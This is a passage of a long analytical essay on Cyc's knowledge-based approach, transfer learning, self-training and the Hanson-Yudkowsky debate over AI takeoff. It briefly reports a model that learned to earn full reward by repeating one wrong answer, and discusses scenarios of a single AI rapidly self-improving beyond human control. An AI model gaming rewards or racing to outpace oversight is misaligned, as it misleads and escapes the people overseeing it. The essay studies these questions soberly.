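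The design prevents some mistakes that a chatbot working alone might make. The assistant can't drop the budget halfway through, and the reasons it gives come from the rules it applied. But a bad translation can still lead to a wrong answer. If the model turns "nothing too spicy" into a request for spicy food, the assistant will recommend the wrong restaurant.

Tudor and colleagues describe working applications, but they don't compare a model with s(CASP) to the same model without it, so their paper isn't a test in the way Olausson's experiment was. Recommending restaurants also takes very little common sense, and Tudor and colleagues acknowledge that small, specialised logic programs lack important context.

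Their system can also enforce rules about what is impossible. This one says that nobody sits and stands at the same time:

`false :- person(X), sit(X), stand(X).`

A similar rule, that a car can only be washed where it is, would stop an assistant from telling the car's owner to walk to the car wash. But somebody has to think of that rule first, and of the rules about slotted spoons and lighters under water. A language model could probably write many of them, since models usually get such facts right when asked directly. But a model that overlooked the car when giving advice might also overlook it when writing the rules.

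### Marcus's claim of vindication

Marcus bases his claim of vindication on AI products that use symbolic tools. Python interpreters and proof checkers manipulate symbols by exact rules. A neural network that writes code, runs it and reads the result is therefore a hybrid system, so its success isn't evidence that neural networks are enough by themselves. He was already making this argument in 2025 about OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, both of which could run code.

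He is right in the ordinary sense of "hybrid". Companies now routinely give their models code to run, and no one would have accepted the Riemann proof without Lean. Anyone who predicted that larger networks would make symbolic software unnecessary was wrong. The session that produced the 3SUM algorithm may be an exception, but the account of it doesn't list the model's tools.

But general tools are different from a hand-built store of common sense. Python has rules for adding numbers and repeating instructions, but none about kettles, daughters or funerals. Sutton could equally count it as support for his view, since it is a general method that lets a system use more computation. A tool also works only on what the model gives it. If the model forgets that the car has to be at the car wash, calculating the walking time correctly won't fix the mistake.

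Mathlib is more awkward for Marcus's critics. Volunteers have been writing it by hand in a formal language since 2017, one definition and one theorem at a time, and by 2025 it had around two million lines. Cyc's staff did the same kind of work, and in Mathlib's case it has been very useful. Mathlib is the only library that Alpöge's proof directly depends on. The proof is much larger than the library, at 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. This is close to what Lenat hoped for when he talked about priming a pump.

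Mathematics suits this kind of project far better than everyday life does. Mathematicians agree on their definitions, their theorems have no exceptions, and the kernel immediately rejects a contribution that doesn't follow from what is already there. Common-sense claims, such as that parents smile at their children's first steps, can't be proven this way. Claude had also already learned a great deal of mathematics from ordinary text, so Mathlib was probably not its main source of knowledge. Mathlib gave Claude exact definitions and proven results to build on, and gave everyone else a fixed statement of the Riemann hypothesis to check the proof against.

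## Does knowing more make a system learn faster?

Each theorem that Mathlib's contributors finished made later ones easier to prove, and Lenat expected knowledge in general to work this way. His 1985 slogan was that the more we know, the more we can learn. Even a very weak effect would make the slogan true, but the knowledge pump needed a strong one, as does any scenario in which a machine quickly surpasses people by accumulating knowledge.

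### How strong the feedback must be

A simple equation makes the difference clear:

`dK/dt = cK^a`

K is how much a system knows, and dK/dt is how fast it gains knowledge. The constant c covers everything else that affects the speed, such as staff or computing power. The exponent a measures how strongly knowledge feeds back into learning, so doubling K multiplies dK/dt by 2ᵃ.

If a is 0, the system learns at the same speed however much it knows, as in Lenat's flat curve for hand-encoding. If a is between 0 and 1, learning speeds up, but each doubling of knowledge still takes longer than the one before. If a is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and K reaches infinity on a finite date. No real system can do that, so some limit that the equation omits, such as running out of things to read,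 would have to slow the growth. If a is negative, knowing more slows learning down.

The table follows an imaginary system that starts with a million facts and at first learns 100,000 a year. The last column stops at 100 million, Lenat's figure for what a typical person knows.

| a | From 1 to 2 million | From 2 to 4 million | From 4 to 8 million | From 1 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 990 years |
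| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 180 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 46 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 18 years |

Lenat's slogan is true in every row except the first. Knowledge alone could drive a takeoff only if a stayed at about 1 or more. With a lower a, a takeoff would need something else, such as AI systems doing AI research, to keep raising c. In Lenat's 1987 sketch, learning by reading sped up for a while and then stopped, so the exponent was not fixed.

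### What Cyc's knowledge saved

Cyc's own totals suggest that a was low. The first million assertions took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. The knowledge base grew thirtyfold while staff productivity rose by about half. If accumulated knowledge caused all of that improvement, a was about 0.1.

The number of assertions doubled about every six years, which is the growth a = 1 would produce with a steady workforce. This supports a higher figure, but the cost per assertion doesn't fit. It held steady from 1990 to 2010 and then dropped sharply, whereas feedback from accumulated knowledge should have lowered it gradually from the start.

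The American defence research agency DARPA paid for a more direct test in the late 1990s. The project's main goal was to let engineers build new systems from a library of reusable parts (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998, *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project*). Teams had to encode enough about international crises to answer an analyst's questions, such as what risks Iran could expect if it sponsored a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia. They started with about 3,000 very general terms, mostly from Cyc.

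Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, studied reuse in the project's first year and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others. They measured the reuse rate as k/n, where n is the number of terms a job needs and k is the number of those terms already in the knowledge base.

One of the participants, SRI International, applied the same measure to its own work over two years. Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000), in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, give these rates for the terms in the final knowledge base:

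| Where the terms could have come from | Terms in rules | Terms in all statements |
|---|---|---|
| The general terms from Cyc | 29% | 16% |
| SRI's own knowledge base after one year | 33% | 21% |
| SRI's own knowledge base just before the final test | 78% | 62% |

The last row is nearly circular, since it compares a knowledge base with a slightly earlier version of itself. The first row is more interesting, because Cyc's staff had not designed those terms with crises in mind. If writing each new term takes the same amount of work and reusing a term takes none, a reuse rate of 16% would make the team about 1.2 times as fast.

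Nobody measured the time saved, and reuse took work. In *Using Prior Knowledge*, Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000) describe how the engineers had to translate Cyc's terms into another format, navigate them, extract the parts they needed, and adapt some of those for their own theorem prover. Later they merged their work with that of two Stanford groups. SRI and one of these groups had represented support for a terrorist attack differently, and they held a meeting to choose between the two representations. They also acknowledge that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's.

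The benefit was very uneven. To ask whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the Shah's reign, SRI's engineers could reuse Cyc's terms for weapons, hostile actions, who performs an action and with what device, and one period starting after another ends. They had to add a term for ballistic missiles. Cyc had all the terms they needed for time, but only some of those they needed for places and actions.

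The most reusable knowledge is the most general, and there isn't much of it, which is a problem for the idea that knowing more makes a system learn faster. Once a system has good terms for time, causes and actions, another million assertions about vampires or oncology will do little to help someone encode a crisis in the Gulf. The exponent would therefore be high early on and low later.

Lenat's one good reply to the study is that SRI reused Cyc's vocabulary and its classification of things but none of its common-sense reasoning, because the general terms came without if-then rules. The project's participants had access to a larger part of Cyc that included rules, but SRI left testing it for future work.

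### What pretraining saves

Experiments with language models give a much larger estimate of how much prior knowledge helps. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading English helps a network learn the programming language Python. They trained some networks only on Python and others on English first, then calculated how much additional Python a network without the English would have needed to do equally well. For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the additional amount was about a thousand times what it had been given.

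Their formula for the value of the English, in characters of Python, was:

value = k × F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here F is the number of characters of Python the network gets, N is its number of weights, and k is a constant. When the network gets ten times as much Python, the English becomes worth only about 1.5 times as much, so the bonus shrinks relative to the amount of Python. By this formula, a thousandfold bonus falls to about 150-fold with 3 million characters of Python and about 23-fold with 30 million.

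We can't work out the value of a from this thousandfold saving, even though the saving seems to support Lenat, because Hernandez and colleagues varied the size of the network and the amount of Python but not the amount of English. Finding a requires varying how much the network has read and measuring how quickly it then learns something new.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did roughly that for the research group Epoch AI. The experiment used 15 snapshots of a single network with 2.8 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each one further on small samples from five sources. This formula fitted the results:

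loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

The loss is the penalty for bad predictions, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of new text, and E is the part of the loss that no training can remove. The other letters are constants that differ from source to source. As p grows, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero but G, the "transfer gap", stays the same, so G limits how much pretraining can help.

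One source was an encyclopedia of an invented universe, for which G was 2.57. Barnett's fitted values imply that the network needed about one-seventieth as much of this text at the end of pretraining as it did after the first 1,000 steps. By then it had read 143 times as much pretraining text, so a was roughly 0.85 over that stretch, which is strong feedback. But the same values imply that continuing pretraining forever would reduce the text needed by only another 14%, so a would fall almost to zero.

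For recent mathematics papers, G was only 0.17. The same calculation implies that more pretraining could still cut the text needed about fortyfold, but that estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the fit. G depends on more than how unfamiliar a subject is. It was 0.55 for a house cat's genome, slightly lower than for the emails of the energy company Enron, apparently because a genome contains little that a language model can learn to predict. The samples were also tiny, and Barnett warns against extending the results to much larger models.

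Still, the pattern resembles the one at SRI. General knowledge makes the first steps in a new subject far easier, and after that the benefit depends on how much the subject overlaps with what the system already knows. Lenat was right that starting with very little knowledge makes learning slow. The evidence for his further claim, that learning keeps accelerating past some threshold, is much weaker.

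### Learning from a few examples

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2020 with GPT-3, and found that larger models tended to gain more from the examples. Hernandez and colleagues offered a speculative explanation. By their formula, pretraining on text gives a model of GPT-3's size the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python before it sees any Python. Adding 300 characters of examples would then multiply its effective data by 2.8. For this estimate, they extrapolated the formula far beyond the sizes they had tested and assumed that text in a prompt works like text in training.

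Some of this learning is recognition of a task the model already knows. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with the correct answers replaced by random ones, and on many classification tasks the scores barely dropped. The models already knew how to do the tasks and had used the examples mainly to identify which one to do. This is a good use of prior knowledge, but it adds nothing to K.

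A better test uses something the model can't already know. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This looks a lot like the reading stage of Lenat's plan, in which he expected a machine to learn from what a book explains. But later that year Seth Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar.

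The model does not retain the Kalamang it learned after the session ends. Developers can have it save notes or search a database, but having notes to consult is not the same as having a skill. Lenat's feedback loop works only if what a system learns changes how well it learns later. In an ordinary language model, that happens only when someone trains it again.

### When knowledge gets in the way

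Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest networks, when pretrained on English and then given plenty of Python, ended up worse at Python than networks that had never seen English. Even 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed did not fix this. The researchers called the effect "ossification" and compared it to an athlete's bad habits. They did not know whether it would also occur in large networks.

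Jiyeon Kim and colleagues looked for a cause in 2024. Each layer of a language model has a large bank of stored patterns, which it mixes to produce its output. If pᵢ is the share of the work that pattern i does, averaged over a lot of text, then "knowledge entropy" is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is about 6.9 when a model uses a thousand patterns equally, and 2.3 when it uses only ten equally. Kim and colleagues measured H at successive points in the pretraining of OLMo, a family of open models with one billion and seven billion weights. H fell steadily, and later versions were worse at both learning new facts and retaining old ones. Boosting the little-used patterns improved learning, which suggests that their low use was part of the cause. But developers usually also make progressively smaller adjustments to the weights during pretraining, so early and late versions differ in more than what they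 know.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of the small OLMo model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After identical training to follow instructions, the version pretrained on more tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that a Google model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than facts consistent with its existing knowledge. As it eventually learned the unfamiliar facts, it also gave more wrong answers to other questions.

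In these cases a is negative, at least for adding facts to a finished model. Lenat could easily have explained this by pointing out that a network keeps everything in the same weights, so new facts disturb old ones, whereas Cyc's staff could add an assertion about kettles without damaging one about cats. Adding knowledge did, however, slow Cyc's searches. The networks' weakness may be temporary. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for the main model, with no separate training run.

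### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, would rather have models remember less. In June 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability. It wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and could look up the date. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, Karpathy argued that memorised text may hold models back because they rely on it too much. He guessed that a core might eventually need only about a billion weights. He still wanted it to have some knowledge, since a system that has to look everything up can't reason internally.

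If he is right, a system can reason well without storing many facts, which the knowledge-is-key thesis seems to rule out. Experiments on small models partly support him. In November 2025 researchers at the Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker, a model with 1.5 billion weights. It got 74.4% on a 2025 American mathematics competition, while DeepSeek's original R1 model, more than 400 times larger, got 70%. On graduate-level science questions, which need more knowledge, VibeThinker got 46.7% and R1 got 71.5%.

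Jack Merullo and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire tried to separate the two inside one model. In 2025 they took an OLMo model with seven billion weights, identified the parts of those weights that seemed mainly to reproduce memorised text, and removed them. The model could then recite almost none of its training data, but it did about as well as before on several tests of logic. It also lost many rarer facts but kept most common ones, such as the capitals of countries. It became much worse at arithmetic, which suggests that it had stored some sums in much the same way as memorised text.

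This counts against the view that a system reasons well because it has a huge number of particular facts, but it counts against Lenat less than it seems to. VibeThinker started from a model that other developers had pretrained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of mathematics. A model may need to read an enormous amount to become good at reasoning, even if it can then do without most of what it read. Nobody has produced a comparable core from a small amount of text without help from a larger model.

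The other reason is that "knowledge" covers more than facts. In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced a model's answers. The most influential documents often contained the answer when the question was factual, but for mathematical problems they usually just showed how to do the same kind of calculation. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted strategies for reasoning as knowledge, so by their definition a cognitive core contains a lot of knowledge.

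If every skill counts as knowledge, as that defence assumes, then no experiment could show that a machine lacked anything else, and the thesis has very little content. The defence also abandons most of what Cyc's staff entered. Everyday facts are harder to leave out of a core than the dates of kings. A core that had to look up whether dead people can read the news would be hopeless at understanding a story, and neither mathematics competitions nor logic puzzles test story understanding.

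### Learning from its own work

The last stage of Lenat's plan was a machine that makes discoveries and learns from them. The crudest way for a language model to imitate this is to train on its own writing. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Rare things disappeared from the output first, and after several generations it was close to gibberish. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline largely stopped if each generation also trained on the original human text. But this only prevents damage, because a model's own writing gives it no new observations of the world.

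The model needs an outside check to gain anything. Mitchell's NELL lacked one, so it trained on its own errors. In mathematics and programming, a computer can provide that check. *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a model that invents short programs as puzzles to solve. In some puzzles it must work out the output from a program and its input, and in others it must work out the missing input or program. The computer runs the code to determine the correct result independently of the model.

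The model also gets a reward for setting good puzzles:

reward = 1 − average success rate, or 0 if no attempt succeeds

A puzzle scores zero if the solver always or never solves it, and 0.875 if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts. The puzzles therefore tend to get harder as the solver improves. A model with seven billion weights, trained without any puzzles written by people, did better overall in mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of them. Larger models also gained more: about 6 percentage points with three billion weights, 10 with seven billion and 13 with 14 billion.

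That is the most encouraging result for Lenat's last stage, because the stronger systems learned more from the same procedure. But all of these models had already been pretrained on human text, and larger models differ from smaller ones in more than how much they know. The puzzles also teach programming skill rather than facts about everyday objects such as kettles.

Without the outside check, this kind of training can fail. In 2025 Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its answer agreed with the majority of its own attempts. Its mathematics improved at first, because the most common answer is often right. With longer training, its scores collapsed because it had learned to earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

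The closest system so far to Lenat's machine that learns by reading is SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built in 2025. Their model read a passage, wrote notes on what followed from it, then trained on those notes. It could then answer 47% of questions about the passage from memory, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave a slightly lower score than training on its own. The team had taught the model to write useful notes by rewarding those that led to correct answers, using questions and answers written by people. As the model trained on new passages, it forgot more and more of the earlier ones.

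## Would takeoff be driven by knowledge or by insight?

A machine that could learn from its own work, as Lenat wanted, might surpass human ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it was the main subject of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about Cyc.

Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself within weeks or hours rather than years. In the extreme version, a small team's "brain in a box in a basement" would out-think everyone else. That could only happen if a few insights into how to build a mind accounted for most of the difference between a weak AI and an extremely powerful one. A program can find an insight without interacting with the outside world, and a good insight improves everything the program does.

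Hanson thought the difference was mostly content, meaning a vast number of facts, skills and innovations that each help a little. No single project could produce all of that, so each would have to trade with others. The whole economy would then speed up together, and nobody would get very far ahead.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both used Eurisko as a test case. If it had stalled because it knew too little, as Lenat believed, then other self-improving programs would also stall until somebody gave them more knowledge. Hanson's praise of Cyc was therefore part of his case against the idea that a small project's AI could rapidly improve itself and overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had stalled because its design wasn't good enough, so a better-designed program might not stall.

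Language models became general by absorbing an enormous amount of human content, which seems to support Hanson's side. Perhaps takeoff will also be driven by knowledge, but it would not follow that takeoff will be gradual or shared.

### A tenfold gain in large and small steps

Suppose an AI project needs a tenfold gain in performance. If each improvement doubles performance, the project needs log 10 / log 2, or about 3.3 improvements. If each raises it by 1%, the project needs log 10 / log 1.01, or about 231. The table shows how long this takes if each improvement takes one team one day, an arbitrary figure chosen to keep the sums simple.

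| Each improvement | Number needed | One team | Ten teams | One team per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles performance | 3.3 | 3.3 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Adds 1% | 231 | 231 days | 23 days | 1 day |

If a small step took as long to find as a doubling, one team would need 70 times as long to get a tenfold gain from small steps. With enough teams the difference disappears, provided that no improvement has to wait for another. A company with thousands of AI researchers might even prefer 231 small problems, which it can divide among them, over four large ones that it has to solve in order. Doublings are usually much harder to find, though. If each one took a year, a single team would reach the tenfold gain sooner through small steps.

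The gains from small improvements also overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several improvements to language model training, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9. If improvements of 1% overlapped to the same degree, 231 of them would produce less than a fivefold gain.

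The size of the steps has a clearer effect on who gets ahead. If ten companies each find 23 different improvements of 1%, a company that uses only its own gets 26% better, while companies that share everything get nearly ten times better. A company that keeps its improvements secret would fall far behind, which is why Hanson expected growth to be shared. But if the gains come as a few doublings and one company finds them all, it is ten times better than its rivals and has little reason to trade with them. Yudkowsky's scenario requires this second situation, along with rivals that are slow to find or copy the same insights.

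### Text that people had already written

People took thousands of years to learn what a language model reads in a few months. Pretraining is fast because people had already done the experiments, made the mistakes and written up the results, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a machine could discover things that nobody knows.

That speed will probably vary a lot by subject. The mathematical proofs of 2026 didn't require new observations of the world, so the models could get a long way by reasoning. A new drug has to be tested in patients, and the results take time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines one version of this problem, that AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The essay concludes that data shortages will probably slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

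Hanson's side can't cite the success of language models as proof that accumulating new knowledge will be easy, nor can Yudkowsky's side cite it as proof that human knowledge will always be necessary. Language models needed human text to become general, but a different kind of system might not, as Sutton expects of machines that learn from experience.

### Knowledge that can be copied

Knowledge spreads slowly among people because each person has to learn it again. A language model's knowledge is in its weights, which anyone who has them can copy. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can transfer in about two minutes. If one copy spends a month learning to design chips and its developers save the updated weights, they can run a million copies with that skill as soon as they have enough computers.

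A takeoff driven by knowledge could therefore be fast, and it needn't be shared, since a company can keep its weights private. Hanson's argument depends on content being too widely scattered for any one project to collect, but pretraining has already let several companies collect a great deal of it.

It is harder to combine what two different models have learned. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought this would be a serious obstacle, because even two AIs of the same design would each form their own concept of an apple and would in effect think in different languages. Hanson expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as most technologies do, and thought this would make sharing easy. The 2023 retrospective on their debate concluded that Hanson was clearly right on this point. Nearly everyone had adopted the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and engineers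 routinely reused what a network had learned in one task for another. They could sometimes combine two networks just by averaging their weights.

Some readers disagreed, pointing out that averaging works only when the networks started from the same trained model, and that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. This objection matters a lot for trade between rival companies, whose models have no common starting point, but less inside a company that runs many copies of one model. If pooling knowledge is easier within a company than between companies, a knowledge-driven takeoff could be more concentrated than Hanson expected.

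Insights can also spread more easily than they do in Yudkowsky's scenario. Google published the Transformer, probably the most valuable single idea in the history of language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. A company that made a similar discovery today would be more likely to keep it secret, but employees change jobs and competitors work on the same problems. A few insights could drive a takeoff and still leave several companies close together.

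### Computing power

In 2008, Yudkowsky paid little attention to computing power and expected better algorithms to matter far more. He estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or maybe even one from 1996. The retrospective judged him quite wrong. It traced modern AI to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose designers ran mostly familiar methods on graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in machine-learning experiments doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold.

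Hanson's view held up much better. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which is a good description of AlexNet. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* extends the point to the field's whole history. Researchers had many of AI's founding ideas in the 1950s and 1960s but lacked the resources to use them, so a lack of ideas probably didn't hold the field back.

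One reader of the retrospective defended Yudkowsky by arguing that if someone had sent today's research papers back to 2008 without any chips, people would probably have made a lot of progress with the computers they had. Another reader noted that training a model takes enormous computing power, but that a laptop can run a good one afterwards. This second point helps Yudkowsky's case only a little, because the models that fit on a laptop in 2023 were much weaker than the leading ones, and the mind he imagined would have been able to learn as well as think.

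The retrospective didn't settle whether progress comes from a few insights or from many small ones. A reader who favoured Hanson cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Another replied that the difference was mostly computing power and the engineering needed to use it, and predicted that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with simple code and no more than two new ideas. They disagreed largely about what counts as an insight, because a hundred fixes that keep a huge training run from crashing can be essential without being insights into intelligence.

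### Measuring the insights

Researchers have since tried to measure how much different improvements contributed. They usually calculate the gain by dividing the number of arithmetic operations an old method needs by the number a new method needs to match it. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of such a large gain. They took a small modern Transformer and removed, one at a time, recent refinements such as changes to how the network keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

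They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. It was about eightfold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, it came to 352-fold. Another factor of 3.7 came from a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a budget between a larger network and more text. (Developers had been making their networks too large.)

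By this estimate, the total gain was 3,360-fold, and those two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. Matching them would take about 720 improvements of 1% each, even if none of the gains overlapped. This is the best quantitative evidence for the insight side. Progress in training methods came mainly from one change of architecture, accompanied by years of minor refinement.

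The estimate's figure for 2023 relies on a very long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The 2022 correction fixed a mistake in budgeting and had nothing to do with how minds work. The result also depends on computing power. For someone who trained only very small models, the same innovations would have improved efficiency about 20-fold over the period.

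Steven Byrnes, who studies the prospect of brain-like AI, explains why this dependence is confusing in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). He imagines that the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if nobody improved the algorithm in between, the usual method would show a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. An apparently steady flow of new ideas could therefore be one old idea that becomes more valuable as people buy more chips.

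### Measuring the data

Other researchers think that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training text. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a published collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

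Training on the 2025 text was 12 times as efficient as training on the 2019 text, while the 2025 recipe improved efficiency only 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a better recipe did not depend on a particular set of texts to work.

This result favours knowledge, since the models improved mainly because of their training text. But people had not discovered much new knowledge between the two collections. GPT-2's training text in 2019 was about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later teams searched far more of the web and trained programs to select the pages most likely to improve a model. Selecting text this way takes ingenuity, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so far.

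Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room for plenty of mediocre text. They also think their comparison undervalues design improvements, because many are meant to make very large training runs possible rather than to save computation in small ones.

The two studies seem to conflict because they measured different things. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, after the field had adopted Transformers, so it leaves out the largest insight that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predicted a fixed kind of text, which captures little of the benefit of choosing better training text. One reasonable reading of both studies is that a single insight, the Transformer, changed the field around 2017, and that better training text then improved Transformers more than further insights did. Epoch AI's *The least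 understood driver of AI progress* also treats better data and a handful of changes that help at large scale as the likely sources of most of the gain.

Byrnes gives an example that fits this reading. In early 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. Seven years later Karpathy's small open model, nanochat, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware may account for a factor of six, better learning algorithms for five, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5, and better data for eight. He chose these guesses partly because they multiply to the right total, but they show how several ordinary improvements can combine into a very large one.

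### Faster progress with an unclear cause

More recent figures show how fast AI is improving better than they show why. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale of ability and estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year. This favours neither side, because a sixfold gain could come from about two and a half doublings or from 180 improvements of 1%, one every two days. Estimates of the rate also vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the models that reach each level of ability with the least compute, includes later training as well as pretraining, and estimates a yearly gain of between 16-fold and 60-fold.

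Algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has better access to the facts than outside researchers do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. This is strong evidence against the idea that developers have simply been building larger models. It doesn't show whether the progress came from a few insights, many refinements or better data, which companies often count as part of their algorithms.

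Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because a company might need relatively little computing power for the final training run and far more for the experiments that show how to do it.

OpenAI has published figures that look more like a sudden breakthrough. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the prediction penalty for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text. The penalty fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An important insight could cause the faster fall, but so could more computing power, better data or AI systems that help with the research. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the change may partly reflect a greater emphasis on programming.

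Pretraining isn't the only source of progress, either. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that reinforcement learning began to work well partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Working out how to do it took insight, but in this case the method depended on the knowledge already in the models, much as Lenat thought it would.

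Lorica also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens and a few of the breakthroughs account for most of the gain, it would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

### AI that designs the experiments

AI systems now do part of AI research, so their strengths and weaknesses as researchers bear on what kind of takeoff to expect. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training text or adapting a trained model. The model under test described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, then wrote the code, carried out the experiment and reported the result. Each run could use up to 40 hours on a single graphics chip.

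The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. At least two experts attempted each problem, and models were compared with the best attempt. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, although the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

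Jaffe and Sherburn then looked at how original the work was. An AI system sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by whether they tuned a known method, combined known methods, changed part of a known method or invented something new. It classified none as inventions. It also found no inventions among about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed experiments.

This favours knowledge over insight, at least for now. The models did better than experts by making good use of what other people had published. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed part of one. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for a new idea, or the problems may not have needed one. These results fit the lore among older AI researchers, which Hanson repeated approvingly in 2011, that supposedly new architectures are nearly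 always rearrangements of old ones.

Rearranging existing knowledge can also produce what most people would call insights. The 2026 algorithm for 3SUM adapted a method from 1982 and refuted an assumption that experts had failed to overturn for decades. If the largest discoveries come from combining ideas already in the literature, a system that has read all of it has an obvious advantage, and the line between knowledge and insight is not very sharp.

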